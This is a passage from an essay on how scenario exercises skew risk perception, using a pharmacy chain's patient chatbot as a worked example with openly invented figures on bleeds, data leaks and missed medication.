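*High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) reports that before the 1984 chemical accident at Bhopal in India, firms in the industry thought such an accident too unlikely to consider. It also describes an experiment in which only 22% of people sought information about probabilities when evaluating risky business decisions. Fewer than 20% of those given exact probabilities mentioned them while thinking aloud. A team given a 10% estimate for the bleed may therefore not use it.

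Insurers made a similar mistake about terrorism. Before 11 September, according to *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012), American commercial policies covered losses from terrorism at almost no extra charge, and regulators gave little thought to what an attack could do to insurers. Afterwards, cover became very expensive, and some firms couldn't buy it at all. The earlier price was almost certainly too low. The later one may have been too high, but insurers had also learned more about how much a single attack could cost, so the rise alone doesn't prove that they overreacted.

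However, it may be hard to alarm people by the right amount. In an insurance experiment with large sums of money at stake, *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that many people would pay nothing to insure against a very unlikely loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Sunstein describes the same pattern as a risk being either "off-screen" or "on-screen". If a scenario exercise just moves a harm from off-screen to on-screen, the pharmacy team could go from ignoring the harm to overspending on preventing it.

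People also become most alarmed about the harms that make the best stories, which aren't necessarily the ones the team underestimates. Suppose the analyst puts the risk of a serious bleed at 10% and of a data leak at 3%, while the team starts with 2% and 5%. After writing a story about each, the team might act as though the risks were 8% and 15%. Its figure for the bleed would then be closer to the analyst's and its figure for the leak further away, though both stories felt equally useful to the people who wrote them. The defence therefore works best when the chain knows which risks its team underestimates. Because developers neglect malicious use, fraud is a good subject for a frightening story. Dosing errors are a poorer one if half the team are pharmacists who have worried about them for years.

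### Harms that make poor stories

Even a well-aimed exercise will tend to leave out harms that have no dramatic moment. The chain's chatbot might waste ten minutes of a patient's time in one conversation out of 20. No one would write a scenario about that, but at 100,000 conversations a week, it would waste about 43,000 hours of patients' time a year.

Some harms of this kind are also dangerous. Sunstein notes that a risk of one in 500,000 may be too small for one person to bother with, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed. Suppose 300,000 of the chain's patients use the chatbot, and a confusing refill reminder leads one in 100 of them to miss a week of blood-pressure tablets. If the missed week gives each of these 3,000 patients an extra one in 10,000 chance of a stroke, the chain should expect 0.3 extra strokes a year, three times the 0.1 serious bleeds it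 expects from out-of-date warfarin doses. These figures are invented too. Although the reminder is the bigger problem in this example, nobody could tell a convincing story about it, because any one patient who had a stroke would probably have had it anyway.

Slow harms, such as the gradual loss of rural branches, have the same disadvantage. Exercises can also miss the harm caused by caution. If the chatbot launches six months late, a patient it would have warned about two interacting medicines may never find out, and she won't appear in any account of what the chatbot did wrong.

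People's preference for certainty could make the neglect worse. According to Sunstein, people will pay far more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both changes prevent the same amount of harm. A team that has read about Denise may keep adding checks until an out-of-date dose is practically impossible, while leaving the refill reminder unchanged.

The chain can reduce this problem by adding two columns to its list, one for the number of people each harm would affect and one for the average loss per person. The team would multiply the columns before discussing any stories. It could also write a few scenarios about totals, such as a Monday when 900 callers wait for a pharmacist because the chatbot confused them all in the same small way. This would make at least one of the dull harms easier to picture, although the team would have to count the callers first.
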